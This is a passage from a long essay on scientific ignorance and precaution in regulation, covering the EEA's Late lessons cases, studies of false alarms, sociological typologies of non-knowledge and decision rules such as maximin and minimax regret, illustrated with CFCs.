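CFCs are one of fourteen case studies in the 2001 volume of *Late lessons*. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards with effects that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. It asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what the costs and benefits were, and what others could learn. Many of the authors had taken part in the events, including Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs. A second volume followed in 2013. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes it as 750 pages long, with cases such as industrial mercury poisoning and pesticides that damaged fertility, and chapters on technologies still in dispute, such as mobile phones.

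The 13 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol were short compared with the delays for some other hazards. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that sharp particles of asbestos dust had injured workers. The British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. In *Climate change*, a chapter in the 2013 volume, Grassl and Metz date the first credible warning about carbon dioxide to 1897, 95 years before governments agreed the United Nations climate convention.

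But these intervals depend on what counts as a warning. Deane described injuries from dust. Nobody connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, until much later, and the European Environment Agency itself classes that cancer as a matter of ignorance before 1959. It treats asbestos disease as a known risk from 1965. The 33 years from then until the ban are harder to excuse than the full hundred. The climate date is even more doubtful. Svante Arrhenius, who made the best-known calculation of the 1890s, expected the warming to be slow and rather welcomed it. Reading his work as an alarm that governments ignored is an example of the hindsight bias that Fischhoff's experiments revealed.

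The agency drew twelve lessons from the cases, the first of which was to acknowledge ignorance as well as risk and uncertainty. It also suggested treating certain properties of a chemical as warning signs of harms that nobody can name. One is persistence, which is how long the chemical stays in the environment. Persistence would have singled out CFCs in 1930 without any knowledge of chlorine chemistry, because it measures how long a mistake would last. It would also single out many harmless substances, so it is more useful for deciding what to monitor than what to ban. The agency also recommended having several ways of meeting the same need, so that society doesn't depend on one chemical as it did on CFCs.

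### The missing false alarms

All fourteen cases in the 2001 volume are missed hazards. The editors say they wanted to include false alarms and invited people from industry to suggest some. One suggestion was an American publication with about 25 examples, but when the editors asked for the strongest half-dozen, the people who had recommended it decided that the examples were not robust enough. In a review also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard found this very odd. A company may abandon a drug because of a worrying laboratory result, and then nobody ever learns whether the drug would have hurt anyone. Maynard added that the authors could not know how often regulators get things right.

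The book collects missed hazards, so it can show how warnings get lost but not what proportion of warnings deserve action. It would have the same 14 chapters whether regulators had ignored 100 warnings in a century or 10,000, as long as 14 had proved correct. But a rule of acting on every warning would be far more sensible in the first case.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to fill the gap by looking for false alarms directly, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner give a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume of *Late lessons*. The team searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation. They accepted a case only if a government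 had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, then at individual studies. The published list divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
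| Critics considered only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion is on the list because a 1994 book dismissed it, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk.

Swine flu was probably the most harmful of the four false alarms. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the influenza of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the disease was several times more common among them than among the unvaccinated. In the other three cases, American regulators required warning labels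 on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, held back the irradiation of food, and encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a crop disease that did less damage than expected.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by sometimes treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argues that such criteria can class even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the list so that anyone could try sorting it, but they doubt that the main result would change.

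The 32 unsettled cases could change the share of false alarms a great deal. Among the settled cases, 4 were false alarms and 28 were real risks, so one in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled risks proved to be imaginary, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to confirm. Hansen and Tickner mention that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

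The list also has omissions. It depends on what critics of regulation chose to complain about, and some of those critics had an interest in making real hazards look imaginary. It leaves out the two possible false alarms that the 2001 volume's editors had themselves mentioned: the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium computer bug. It also leaves out the rules on recombinant DNA, though routine work with K-12 would be a strong candidate for a false alarm. The definition excludes alarms that led to no regulation, such as the fear of the MMR vaccine that lowered vaccination rates in Britain.

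Hansen and Tickner say that a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed hazard, because people notice the mistake and can reverse it. That was true of swine flu, where the mistake was obvious within a year, but it took longer with food irradiation. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

They think regulators so rarely act too soon because procedures are slow, courts demand strong evidence and companies challenge the rules. If they are right, that would explain the small number of false alarms, since weak warnings seldom led to regulation. The count is then a poor guide to how many false alarms there would be if regulators began to act on weaker evidence, as supporters of precaution want.

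## How ignorance became a subject of research, 1980s to 2021

The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* was to acknowledge ignorance as well as risk. It relied on distinctions that sociologists of science had drawn in the 1980s and 1990s. Until then, most writers on science had treated ignorance as a gap that research had not yet filled, and had seen little in it to explain. The sociologists asked why research left some gaps and not others. The habits that had led chemists to test CFCs only for flammability and toxicity could lead researchers to miss other hazards too.

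### From Fleck to Ravetz

Wehling traces the idea to Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist who published a book on scientific facts in 1935. Fleck argued that scientists learn to see what they study by joining a group with a common "thought style". For example, a student looking through a microscope for the first time sees a confusion of shapes, and needs training to pick out the bacteria. But the same training makes it harder to notice anything that doesn't fit the thought style. Scientists can reduce ordinary bias by being more careful, but Fleck thought that nobody could do science without such training, so even good scientists would have blind spots.

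The idea had little influence for decades. Fleck was a Jewish scientist writing in German in the 1930s, with no training in philosophy or sociology, and he had no famous disaster to cite. By the 1980s there had been several such disasters, and three writers took up the subject between 1985 and 1987.

The psychologist Michael Smithson was the first of these researchers. Some sociologists had recently argued that true beliefs need the same kind of explanation as false ones, since social pressures help to produce both. Smithson concluded that these pressures must also shape what people do not know. He said little about how they do so, but his conclusion gave other researchers a subject to investigate.

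The American sociologist Robert Merton used the term "specified ignorance" for recognising what scientists do not yet know but need to know to learn more. The refrigerator firm's question about liver damage is an example. Merton pointed out that specifying ignorance takes skill, and that people with different theories do it differently. He described four groups of sociologists studying deviant behaviour, each of which had picked out different questions as worth answering. It follows that some questions remain unspecified because they are hard to study or unlikely to bring anyone money or prestige. Merton did not pursue this, perhaps because he thought of specifying ignorance mainly as the first step towards removing it.

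Jerome Ravetz, a philosopher of science, was less hopeful. He wrote of "science-based ignorance", a lack of necessary knowledge about things that exist in nature only because people put them there. In 1900 there were no CFCs in the stratosphere to be ignorant about. Midgley and his colleagues created that ignorance when they created the refrigerant. Ravetz also claimed that relevant ignorance grows faster than knowledge. That is hard to accept as a finding, because measuring ignorance would mean counting things nobody has thought of. The weaker claim, that inventions create new ignorance, is surely right.

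### Two typologies and one crop

The British sociologist Brian Wynne approached the subject through hazardous waste. His *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems* (1984) distinguished imprecise measurements from disagreements about what the assessors are measuring. Suppose a factory stores a lethal gas miles from the nearest house. One assessor calls it a low-risk factory. Another calls it a dangerous factory in a low-risk place, and worries that someone will build houses nearby. Better measurements of the gas would not settle their disagreement, even though they may believe it is about numbers.

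*Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne, 1992) turned this into a four-part typology of risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. The conference slides *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019) restated it with one addition. Indeterminacy means that the outcome depends on conditions that nobody fully controls, and that people apply their knowledge beyond the limited conditions in which they gained it. It can affect even a risk that seems thoroughly understood, so it is not a further step on a scale from knowing a lot to knowing nothing. For example, the refrigerator firm's repair records come from machines that trained mechanics serviced. If owners start doing their own repairs, the leak rate may change, however many records the firm has.

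Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, arranged the possibilities in a grid, with people's confidence about the outcomes on one axis and their confidence about the probabilities on the other (Stirling 2012, *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*).

| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
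| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling uses "ambiguity" for cases where people know how probable an outcome is but disagree about what it amounts to. They can disagree even after it has happened. He also insists that the grid records how people regard their knowledge, not how good it is, so two assessors with the same data may put the same technology in different cells.

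His advice differs for each cell. Calculation is useful for risk, though people still have to decide which harms to include and how to weigh them. For uncertainty, he recommends ranges, scenarios and tests of how much the answer changes when an assumption changes. For ambiguity, he recommends public debate, because no general analytical method can guarantee a single best answer when people rank the outcomes differently. He sees ignorance as a reason to keep several technologies going, because a society that commits to one tends to lose the others.

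Wynne and Stirling have both written a good deal about genetically modified (GM) crops. Suppose a company wants to sell maize with an added gene that protects it against a weedkiller. Researchers can measure how far the pollen travels, so that is a matter of risk. They also know that the gene might spread to other plants and make them troublesome, but they may have no good basis for estimating how likely that is over twenty years, so that is a matter of uncertainty. Any effect that nobody has thought of is a matter of ignorance. Both men would agree with these classifications.

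Wynne and Stirling disagree about which other problems need a name. Field trials may show that the pollen rarely reaches neighbouring farms if growers leave a wide enough strip of bare land, but it is indeterminate, in Wynne's terms, whether thousands of farmers will go on leaving that strip when maize prices rise. Stirling's grid has no cell for this, so an assessor using it would have to treat the farmers' behaviour as a doubtful probability or a missing outcome. A second kind of problem arises when everyone agrees that 1 seed in 200 on an organic farm carries the new gene, but the organic farmer considers this a serious harm and the company considers it no harm. Stirling thinks much of the GM controversy is of this second kind. People disagreed about whether harm meant damage to health, to wildlife, to rural livelihoods or to farmers' control over their own seed.

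Wynne's original four categories did not cover cases where people agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is bad. By 2019 he had added "ambiguities" to his list and said that Stirling had improved the scheme, so the two schemes are now closer. The difference still matters to regulators, because they can learn something about bare strips by inspecting farms, but inspections cannot settle what counts as harm.

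Some disputes over GM crops are about biology rather than values. *How biological background assumptions influence scientific risk evaluation* compares two risk analyses of plants that combine several genetic modifications. The analysts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at least partly because they started from different biological assumptions, and more data might not have settled the matter. Their disagreement is closer to the case of the two assessors and the remote factory than to ambiguity.

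Wynne also reprints an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A British commission on farm biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that assessed GM plants whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which ones. The commission then suggested he warn ministers that there might be some his committee could not address. He refused, saying, "We can't proceed on the basis of imaginings from some fevered brow." He was right that a committee cannot test for a harm nobody has described, but the commission had asked only for a caveat. Without one, ministers could easily assume that a plant with no known harms was harmless.

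### Agnotology, undone science and cultures of non-knowledge

In 1995 the American historian Robert Proctor published *Cancer Wars*, in which he asked why researchers had studied some causes of cancer so much less than others. He wanted historians to explain discoveries that had not happened as well as those that had. He later called the study of ignorance "agnotology", and in 2008 he and Londa Schiebinger published a collection of essays under that name. Proctor described ignorance that results from unplanned neglect, ignorance that someone creates on purpose, and "virtuous" ignorance, where people choose not to learn something because the knowledge could do harm.

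Most work in agnotology has dealt with deliberately created ignorance, and its main case is tobacco. From the 1950s to the 1990s, American cigarette manufacturers obscured the link between smoking and lung cancer. They could do this without showing that cigarettes were safe, by describing the evidence as uncertain or flawed so that smokers and politicians would think scientists were still undecided. In a 1969 memorandum, the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway found the same tactics in disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

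Wehling objects that most agnotology does not challenge the traditional picture of science. In its accounts, scientists know the truth and outsiders obscure it. That describes tobacco well, but it cannot explain why nobody asked about the stratosphere in 1930, when there was no finding to obscure.

Since about 2007, David Hess, Scott Frickel and other American sociologists have studied "undone science", research that campaigners or community groups think would benefit many people but that nobody funds or completes. Examples include studies of the long-term risks of GM crops and of nanotechnology. The sociologists blame unequal power, since governments and companies pay for most research and the people who want these studies usually cannot. Losing funding can also stop a study that has already begun. June Jeon spent time with environmental scientists and described how readily they dropped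 a topic when its funding ended. They told themselves that a mature scientist is always open to new problems, and so came to see the change of topic as a scientific decision.

A study can be called undone only after someone has identified it, so this research mostly concerns known unknowns. It also relies on the campaigners' judgement that the study would have been worth doing. Hess adds that even a funded study may be impossible to carry out in time for the decision that depends on it.

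Wehling belonged to a German group that returned to Fleck's question of what scientists miss because of how they work. Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific Cultures of Non-Knowledge in the Controversy over Genetically Modified Organisms (GMO)*, conducted 36 interviews in Germany, 15 of them with active scientists, and compared molecular biologists with ecologists. They asked how long and over how wide an area each group observes something before calling it safe, and how each handles unexpected results. The length of observation can matter a great deal. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters 15 to 20 years later.

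The molecular biologists controlled their experiments closely, and the more they did so, the more they left out. "I have to define my system very precisely to get answers," one said. When an experiment failed, they often adjusted the conditions until it worked, without finding out what had gone wrong. One recalled a project in which the researchers did investigate why their herbicide-resistant plants had died, and made a major discovery. A colleague said that this was unusual, because researchers normally had a set topic and needed something to present.

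The ecologists expected surprises. Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues (2010), in *Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics*, quote one who described going outside with few fixed ideas and looking at what was happening. The results of this approach are often weak evidence and predict little. Böschen and colleagues also describe a third culture, that of doctors who learn from individual patients. These doctors notice things that controlled studies miss, but one patient cannot reveal a pattern across a population. Böschen and colleagues consider the three cultures equally valid in general and think regulators should draw on all of them.

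The evidence for these types is fairly thin, because it comes from a few scientists in one country. The types are also simplified. For example, at a 2005 conference held by Greenpeace and a German environmental institute, well-established biologists stressed that gene regulation is complex and poorly understood, much as an ecologist might have done.

Still, the distinction helps to explain a European Union rule that companies must keep monitoring a GM crop after they begin to sell it. Where the risk assessment has identified a possible harm, they test for that harm, as molecular biologists would. They must also carry out "general surveillance" for effects that nobody predicted, which is closer to an ecologist's way of working. General surveillance is one of the few official procedures designed for unknown unknowns. Böschen and colleagues report disputes over where to look, for how long and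 at which species, and over what should count as unusual. If an inspector finds fewer butterflies beside a maize field, for example, the cause could be the crop or a wet summer.

### Post-normal science and technologies of humility

Ravetz and Silvio Funtowicz proposed "post-normal science" for decisions in which the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and there is little time. The name plays on "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for solving problems within a framework that scientists share. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that specialists alone could not check the quality of a scientific argument under these conditions. They wanted an "extended peer community" that included people outside science, such as those the decision would affect. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 were an earlier example of such a community.

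Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard University, made a related proposal in 2003. She thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis encouraged governments to believe they had more control than they did, and she wanted to supplement these methods with "technologies of humility", her term for habits of asking four questions: what is the purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can anyone know? Asking the first question about the weedkiller-resistant maize might lead officials to compare it with other ways of controlling weeds, which a safety test alone would not do. Asking the last would lead them to consider who would notice if something went wrong.

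Both proposals widen the discussion, but neither settles who should take part or when to stop talking and decide. The Cambridge board also proposed rules close to those the experts had already written. Outsiders are more likely to make a difference when they know something the specialists don't, as farmers do about how people actually use weedkiller.

### A request to historians

In 2021 the *Journal for the History of Knowledge* published a special issue called "Histories of Ignorance", to which Wehling contributed. In the *Introduction*, Verburgt and Burke asked historians to stop telling the history of science only as a steady advance of knowledge into ignorance, and to find out who was ignorant of what, when, where and why, and with what consequences. They also wanted to know who had decided that something could not be known, or that certain people were not worth asking.

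The history of ignorance is hard to write because its subject is an absence. Verburgt and Burke describe three approaches. Some historians start from a later discovery and work back to the time before it, which risks making earlier people look foolish. Others broaden the subject to include secrecy, lies and error, which leave documents behind. A third group studies knowledge and ignorance together, for example by comparing what rich and poor readers could learn from different editions of the same book. Verburgt and Burke suggest that future work should examine the everyday ignorance of decision-makers, such as rulers, company directors and investors, and how people have thought about unknowns when facing their own possible extinction. The arguments over atmospheric ignition would be a good case for such work.

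They admit that they let contributors define ignorance very broadly, to include doubt, failure and forgetting, because they thought it was too early for a strict definition. That makes sense for a new field, but it makes it harder to say what the field has found.

### Three objections

A regulator might object that these theories explain why a hazard was missed only after someone else has discovered it. Nobody used Fleck's theory to predict the ozone hole, and no event could disprove the claim that every science has blind spots.

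Wynne replies that people can tell when they are likely to be missing more, even if they cannot say what it is. He expects more surprises when companies rush to sell products based on immature science, though he gives no figures. Böschen and colleagues similarly look for indirect signs that a technology may hold unknown dangers. The idea comes from the regulation of chemicals, where persistence is one such sign. Researchers could test it by checking whether, among chemicals approved fifty years ago, the persistent ones caused more unexpected harm than the others.

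The work on cultures of non-knowledge suggests that molecular biologists will tend to misjudge what happens outside the laboratory. Asilomar supports this only in part. The molecular biologists there did know too little about bacteria in the gut, but this led them to overestimate the danger of E. coli K-12. Knowing what a group is ignorant of is therefore not enough to predict whether it will overlook a danger or imagine one.

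The field may also blur the difference between not knowing and deceiving, an objection Verburgt and Burke acknowledge. A misleading advertisement does not make a smoker ignorant of the cancer risk if he never knew about it. He stays ignorant, and the company has produced confusion or doubt. Smithson's point that ignorance always belongs to someone helps here, because the tobacco companies knew about the risk while the public was ignorant of it.

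Böschen and colleagues reply that intention is a matter of degree. They classify ignorance by whether people are aware of it, how far they intend it and how long it is likely to last. In their scheme, a scientist who isn't interested in a question and a laboratory that keeps using an unsuitable test out of habit both fall between an innocent gap and a deliberate lie. These middle cases are probably common, and an account that allowed only for honest ignorance and fraud would miss them. But a historian who uses one word for the whole range still has to specify which kind they mean, because it takes much stronger evidence to accuse a company of concealment than to show that it failed to ask.

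The most worrying objection is that anyone can use these ideas to manufacture doubt. A cigarette company, for example, can argue that scientific knowledge always has blind spots and depends on social pressures. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had spent much of his career showing how scientists construct facts, worried in 2004 that people who denied global warming were using arguments like his. Campaigners against a technology can also use these ideas to cast doubt on evidence that it is safe. Böschen and colleagues write that when tests find no harm from a GM plant, it is equally reasonable to conclude that the plant is harmless or to suspect unknown unknowns. If that is always so, no test result could count as evidence that a GM plant or a vaccine is safe.

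Agnotology has done more than most fields to expose manufactured doubt, because its researchers read the tobacco companies' own files. That method doesn't show how to tell an honest doubt from a manufactured one when the files are still closed. It is more useful then to ask whether the doubt is specific. People can check the claim that "nobody has studied the wild plants beside these fields for more than three years", and a longer study can remove the doubt. The cigarette companies went on calling the evidence unproven as it accumulated, so their doubts did not go away when researchers answered them.

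No study can rule out unknown unknowns, and a general warning about them may well be true. But the warning applies to every new product, so it is not by itself a reason to reject any particular one. It is a better reason for measures that don't require knowing what the harm will be, such as monitoring a product after it goes on sale and keeping alternatives available.

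## Precaution and other rules for deciding without probabilities, since 1992

Officials have to decide whether to allow a product's sale before they can monitor it, often with no sound estimate of how likely harm is. In the 1970s West Germany based its environmental policy on *Vorsorge*, roughly "precaution", and the idea spread into treaties. Sunstein (2003) reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that at least 14 international documents contained some version of it.

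### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". In the 1970s, the makers of CFCs called the threat to ozone an unproven theory. Under the Rio wording, that would not have been sufficient reason to delay a ban on CFC spray cans, which were easy to replace. A government could still have refused to ban CFCs in refrigerators because the substitutes cost too much.

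In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the precautionary principle, given in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", so the harm need not be serious or irreversible. People should then take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous, but the Wingspread version would have required the company to show that they were safe.

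The statement does not specify how much proof is enough or which precautions to take. Sunstein quotes a list by the lawyer Richard Stewart that ranges from merely allowing regulation to prohibition, with safety margins and a duty to use the best available technology in between. Two governments could both claim to follow the principle while one ordered better seals on refrigerators and the other banned the gas inside them.

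Both wordings also apply only to threats that somebody has raised. In 1930 nobody had suggested that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, so neither wording would have given regulators a reason to restrict them on that ground. If General Motors had had to prove the gases safe, it might have tested them more widely, but only for harms people could think of.

### Three rules and one table

Mathematicians and economists had been devising more exact rules for choosing without probabilities since the 1940s. Suppose the refrigerator firm can release its new gas everywhere, try it in one town first, or withhold it. The table gives the net benefit to society, in arbitrary units, for each outcome. The trial has a higher net benefit than full release if the gas causes minor harm, because the firm can correct the fault before selling more machines.

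| | Harmless | Minor harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
| **Staged trial** | 70 | 40 | −80 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst cases are −1,000, −80 and 0, so the firm withholds the gas. Maximax means choosing the option with the best best case. The best cases are 100, 70 and 0, so the firm releases it.

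Under minimax regret, the firm chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option for the outcome that occurs. If the gas is harmless, release is best, and the regret is 30 for the trial and 100 for withholding. If it does minor harm, the trial is best, and the regret is 20 for release and 40 for withholding. If it does severe harm, withholding is best, and the regret is 80 for the trial and 1,000 for release. The largest regrets are therefore 1,000 for release, 100 for withholding and 80 for the trial, so the firm chooses the trial.

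All three rules have faults. A firm using maximin would withhold the gas even if severe harm were almost impossible, and one using maximax would release it even if severe harm were almost certain. Minimax regret has the stranger fault that losing an option the firm would not have chosen anyway can change its choice. If a new law forbids full release, for example, the best result for a harmless gas becomes the trial's 70, so the largest regret from withholding falls from 100 to 70. The trial's largest regret is still 80, so the firm switches from the trial to withholding.

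Adding an outcome that was not on the list can change which option a rule favours. If the gas poisons wells, release is worth −3,000, the trial −400 and withholding 0. Maximin and maximax still favour the same options as before, but minimax regret now favours withholding. An unlisted outcome can also count against withholding. If the outcome added to the original list is instead a dangerous fault in the old refrigerators that people keep using, withholding is worth −200, the trial 30 and release 90. Maximin then favours the trial, whose worst case is −80.

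The firm cannot do either calculation while the column is missing. Each rule uses only the numbers that somebody has written down, so the "worst case" is the worst one on the list. For CFCs in 1930, that list covered fire and poisoning.

### Ellsberg's urns

Many decision theorists thought such rules were unnecessary. Economists had long doubted whether Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty affected what people do. People bet on horses and elections without knowing the probabilities, and the odds they accept seem to show the probabilities they have in mind. The American statistician Leonard Savage had proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if every event had a probability.

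Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote about the secrecy surrounding atmospheric ignition, described bets in which many reasonable people break these axioms (*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, 1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, much like the urns Keynes used to explain the weight of an argument. A player wins $100 by drawing the colour they bet on.

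Most people prefer the known urn when red wins, which suggests they think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 50%. They also prefer the known urn when black wins, which suggests the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so no probabilities can explain both choices.

A second experiment used one urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But they would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Ellsberg explained this with a rule that combines a person's best estimate of the chance of winning with the lowest chance that the evidence allows. The more confident the person is in the estimate, the more weight it gets. If the two get equal weight, the bets score as follows:

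red = 1/3

black = ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 0 = 1/6

red or yellow = ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2

black or yellow = 2/3

A bet on red ranks above a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" ranks above one on "red or yellow", which matches most people's choices. Someone with complete confidence in the estimate would use it as a probability, and someone with no confidence in it would follow maximin.

The refrigerator firm could use the same rule. Suppose its best estimates are 80% for harmless, 15% for minor harm and 5% for severe harm. The expected value is then 58 for the trial and 33 for release. If the firm cannot rule out severe harm, the worst it can expect from the trial is −80. It should choose the trial if it gives its best estimates more than about 58% of the weight, and otherwise withhold the gas.

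It is harder to say whether people *should* choose this way. Some of the decision theorists Ellsberg questioned thought they had made a mistake and wanted to correct it. Others, including Savage himself, stood by their choices. A player who may pick the winning colour can also toss a coin to choose it, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn holds. Ellsberg did not allow this in his version, and people who live with a new gas cannot do it either, because they are always betting that the gas is harmless.

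The urns show that an unknown probability can affect a decision differently from a known one, even when the best estimate is the same. They do not show how ignorance affects a decision, because the players know every colour that could be drawn.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In the table, maximin favours withholding because withholding always scores 0. Sunstein, an American law professor, objects that doing nothing is rarely so safe. He defines strong precaution as a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because each creates some risk.

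In 1930, a strict precautionary rule would have forbidden the use of CFCs in refrigerators, since nobody could show that they were harmless. It would also have forbidden keeping the old refrigerants, which were already killing people.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. At worst, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Each life saved would therefore cost between about $2 million and $40 million. Sunstein adds that large expenses can damage health too, presumably because they leave people with less money for other things that keep them well.

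He thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they tend to assume nature is benign. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

Sunstein accepts weak versions such as Rio's, which he calls a truism. But he also cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem, so the truism was worth stating. His objection is a little unfair to the Wingspread statement, which calls for examining all the alternatives, "including no action". However, the statement does not explain how to choose when every alternative raises a threat.

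Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, answers by restricting the cases in which people should use maximin. Gardiner, a philosopher, took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a fourth:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that they cannot accept.
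4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

In the table, a result of −1,000 may well be unacceptable, which counts against release. But a loss of 80 may be bearable, and a gain of 70 may matter a great deal if the new gas replaces one that kills people. Gardiner's conditions therefore give no clear reason to withhold the gas rather than try it in one town. The conditions make his principle much more sensible than unlimited maximin, but they also mean it covers fewer of the cases in which campaigners want to use it.

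Some philosophers doubt that one rule can describe precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigational systems and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a desire to avoid risk justifies focusing on bad outcomes better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. People often pay to avoid a disaster whose probability they know. Most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, though the average loss from the gamble is $19.80. On this view, a regulator could have reason to be cautious even after the experts had agreed on a probability.

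The philosopher Daniel Steel has defended a broader principle than Gardiner's by requiring precautions to be proportionate. In his account, any version of the principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should do about it. His first test of proportionality is consistency: the version people use to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. His second is efficiency: people should prefer the less costly among precautions that pass the first test.

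In 1930, a rule forbidding any gas with a conceivable danger would have failed the consistency test, because it would have forbidden both CFCs and the refrigerants they replaced. A rule forbidding only gases known to kill people in ordinary use would have passed, but it would have allowed CFCs. By 1975, regulators could have used a rule that forbade a gas only if there was a plausible mechanism for harm and the harm would be serious and lasting. That rule would have counted against CFC spray cans without forbidding the substitutes, as long as nobody had comparable evidence against the substitutes.

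Steel's tests answer the charge that precaution forbids everything, but people can still adjust the required evidence until the rule gives the answer they want. A government could limit this by fixing the standard before it knows which products will fail. Sunstein also wants governments to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only research, somewhat better evidence a public warning, and strong evidence legal controls. Steel and Sunstein are therefore closer in practice than their views of the principle suggest.

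### Dangers that nobody can name

Steel's tests and Gardiner's fourth condition assume that people can describe the danger. Hansson asks what to do when they cannot. In his example, someone has bred an earthworm that aerates soil better than the common earthworm and would eventually replace it. Scientists have checked every specific worry, such as erosion and disease, and found no problem. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse to release the worm, because it might have effects that nobody has thought of.

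Almost any decision might have terrible effects that nobody has thought of. For example, a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark could conceivably lead to a nuclear war. In 1996 Hansson proposed four informal criteria for distinguishing cases like the bridge from cases like the earthworm. Each can be tested against the earlier cases.

Hansson calls the first test asymmetry of uncertainty. Building the bridge might cause a war, but so might not building it, and nobody has reason to think one more likely than the other. Introducing the new worm is much more uncertain than keeping the one farmers already know. Hansson considers asymmetry necessary but not sufficient. CFCs pass this test, since people knew far more about how the old refrigerants behaved. But asymmetry favours whatever already exists, and the old refrigerants were deadly. Asymmetry is a reason to look for hidden dangers in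 CFCs, but it cannot show that they outweigh the known dangers of the old refrigerants.

The second criterion is novelty, because unknown dangers come mainly from things nobody has tried. This criterion worked fairly well at Asilomar, where biologists worried least about combining genes from bacteria that already exchange them in nature. But it works badly for old materials used in new amounts, such as asbestos and carbon dioxide.

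Hansson's third criterion is whether the effects have limits in space and time. A trial in one town can do less damage than worldwide sales if the gas stays in the town and breaks down quickly. CFCs did neither, so this criterion would have identified them as a concern without any knowledge of ozone chemistry. But applying the criterion requires knowing those limits. The planners of Castle Bravo misjudged the limits of fallout because they relied on one earlier test.

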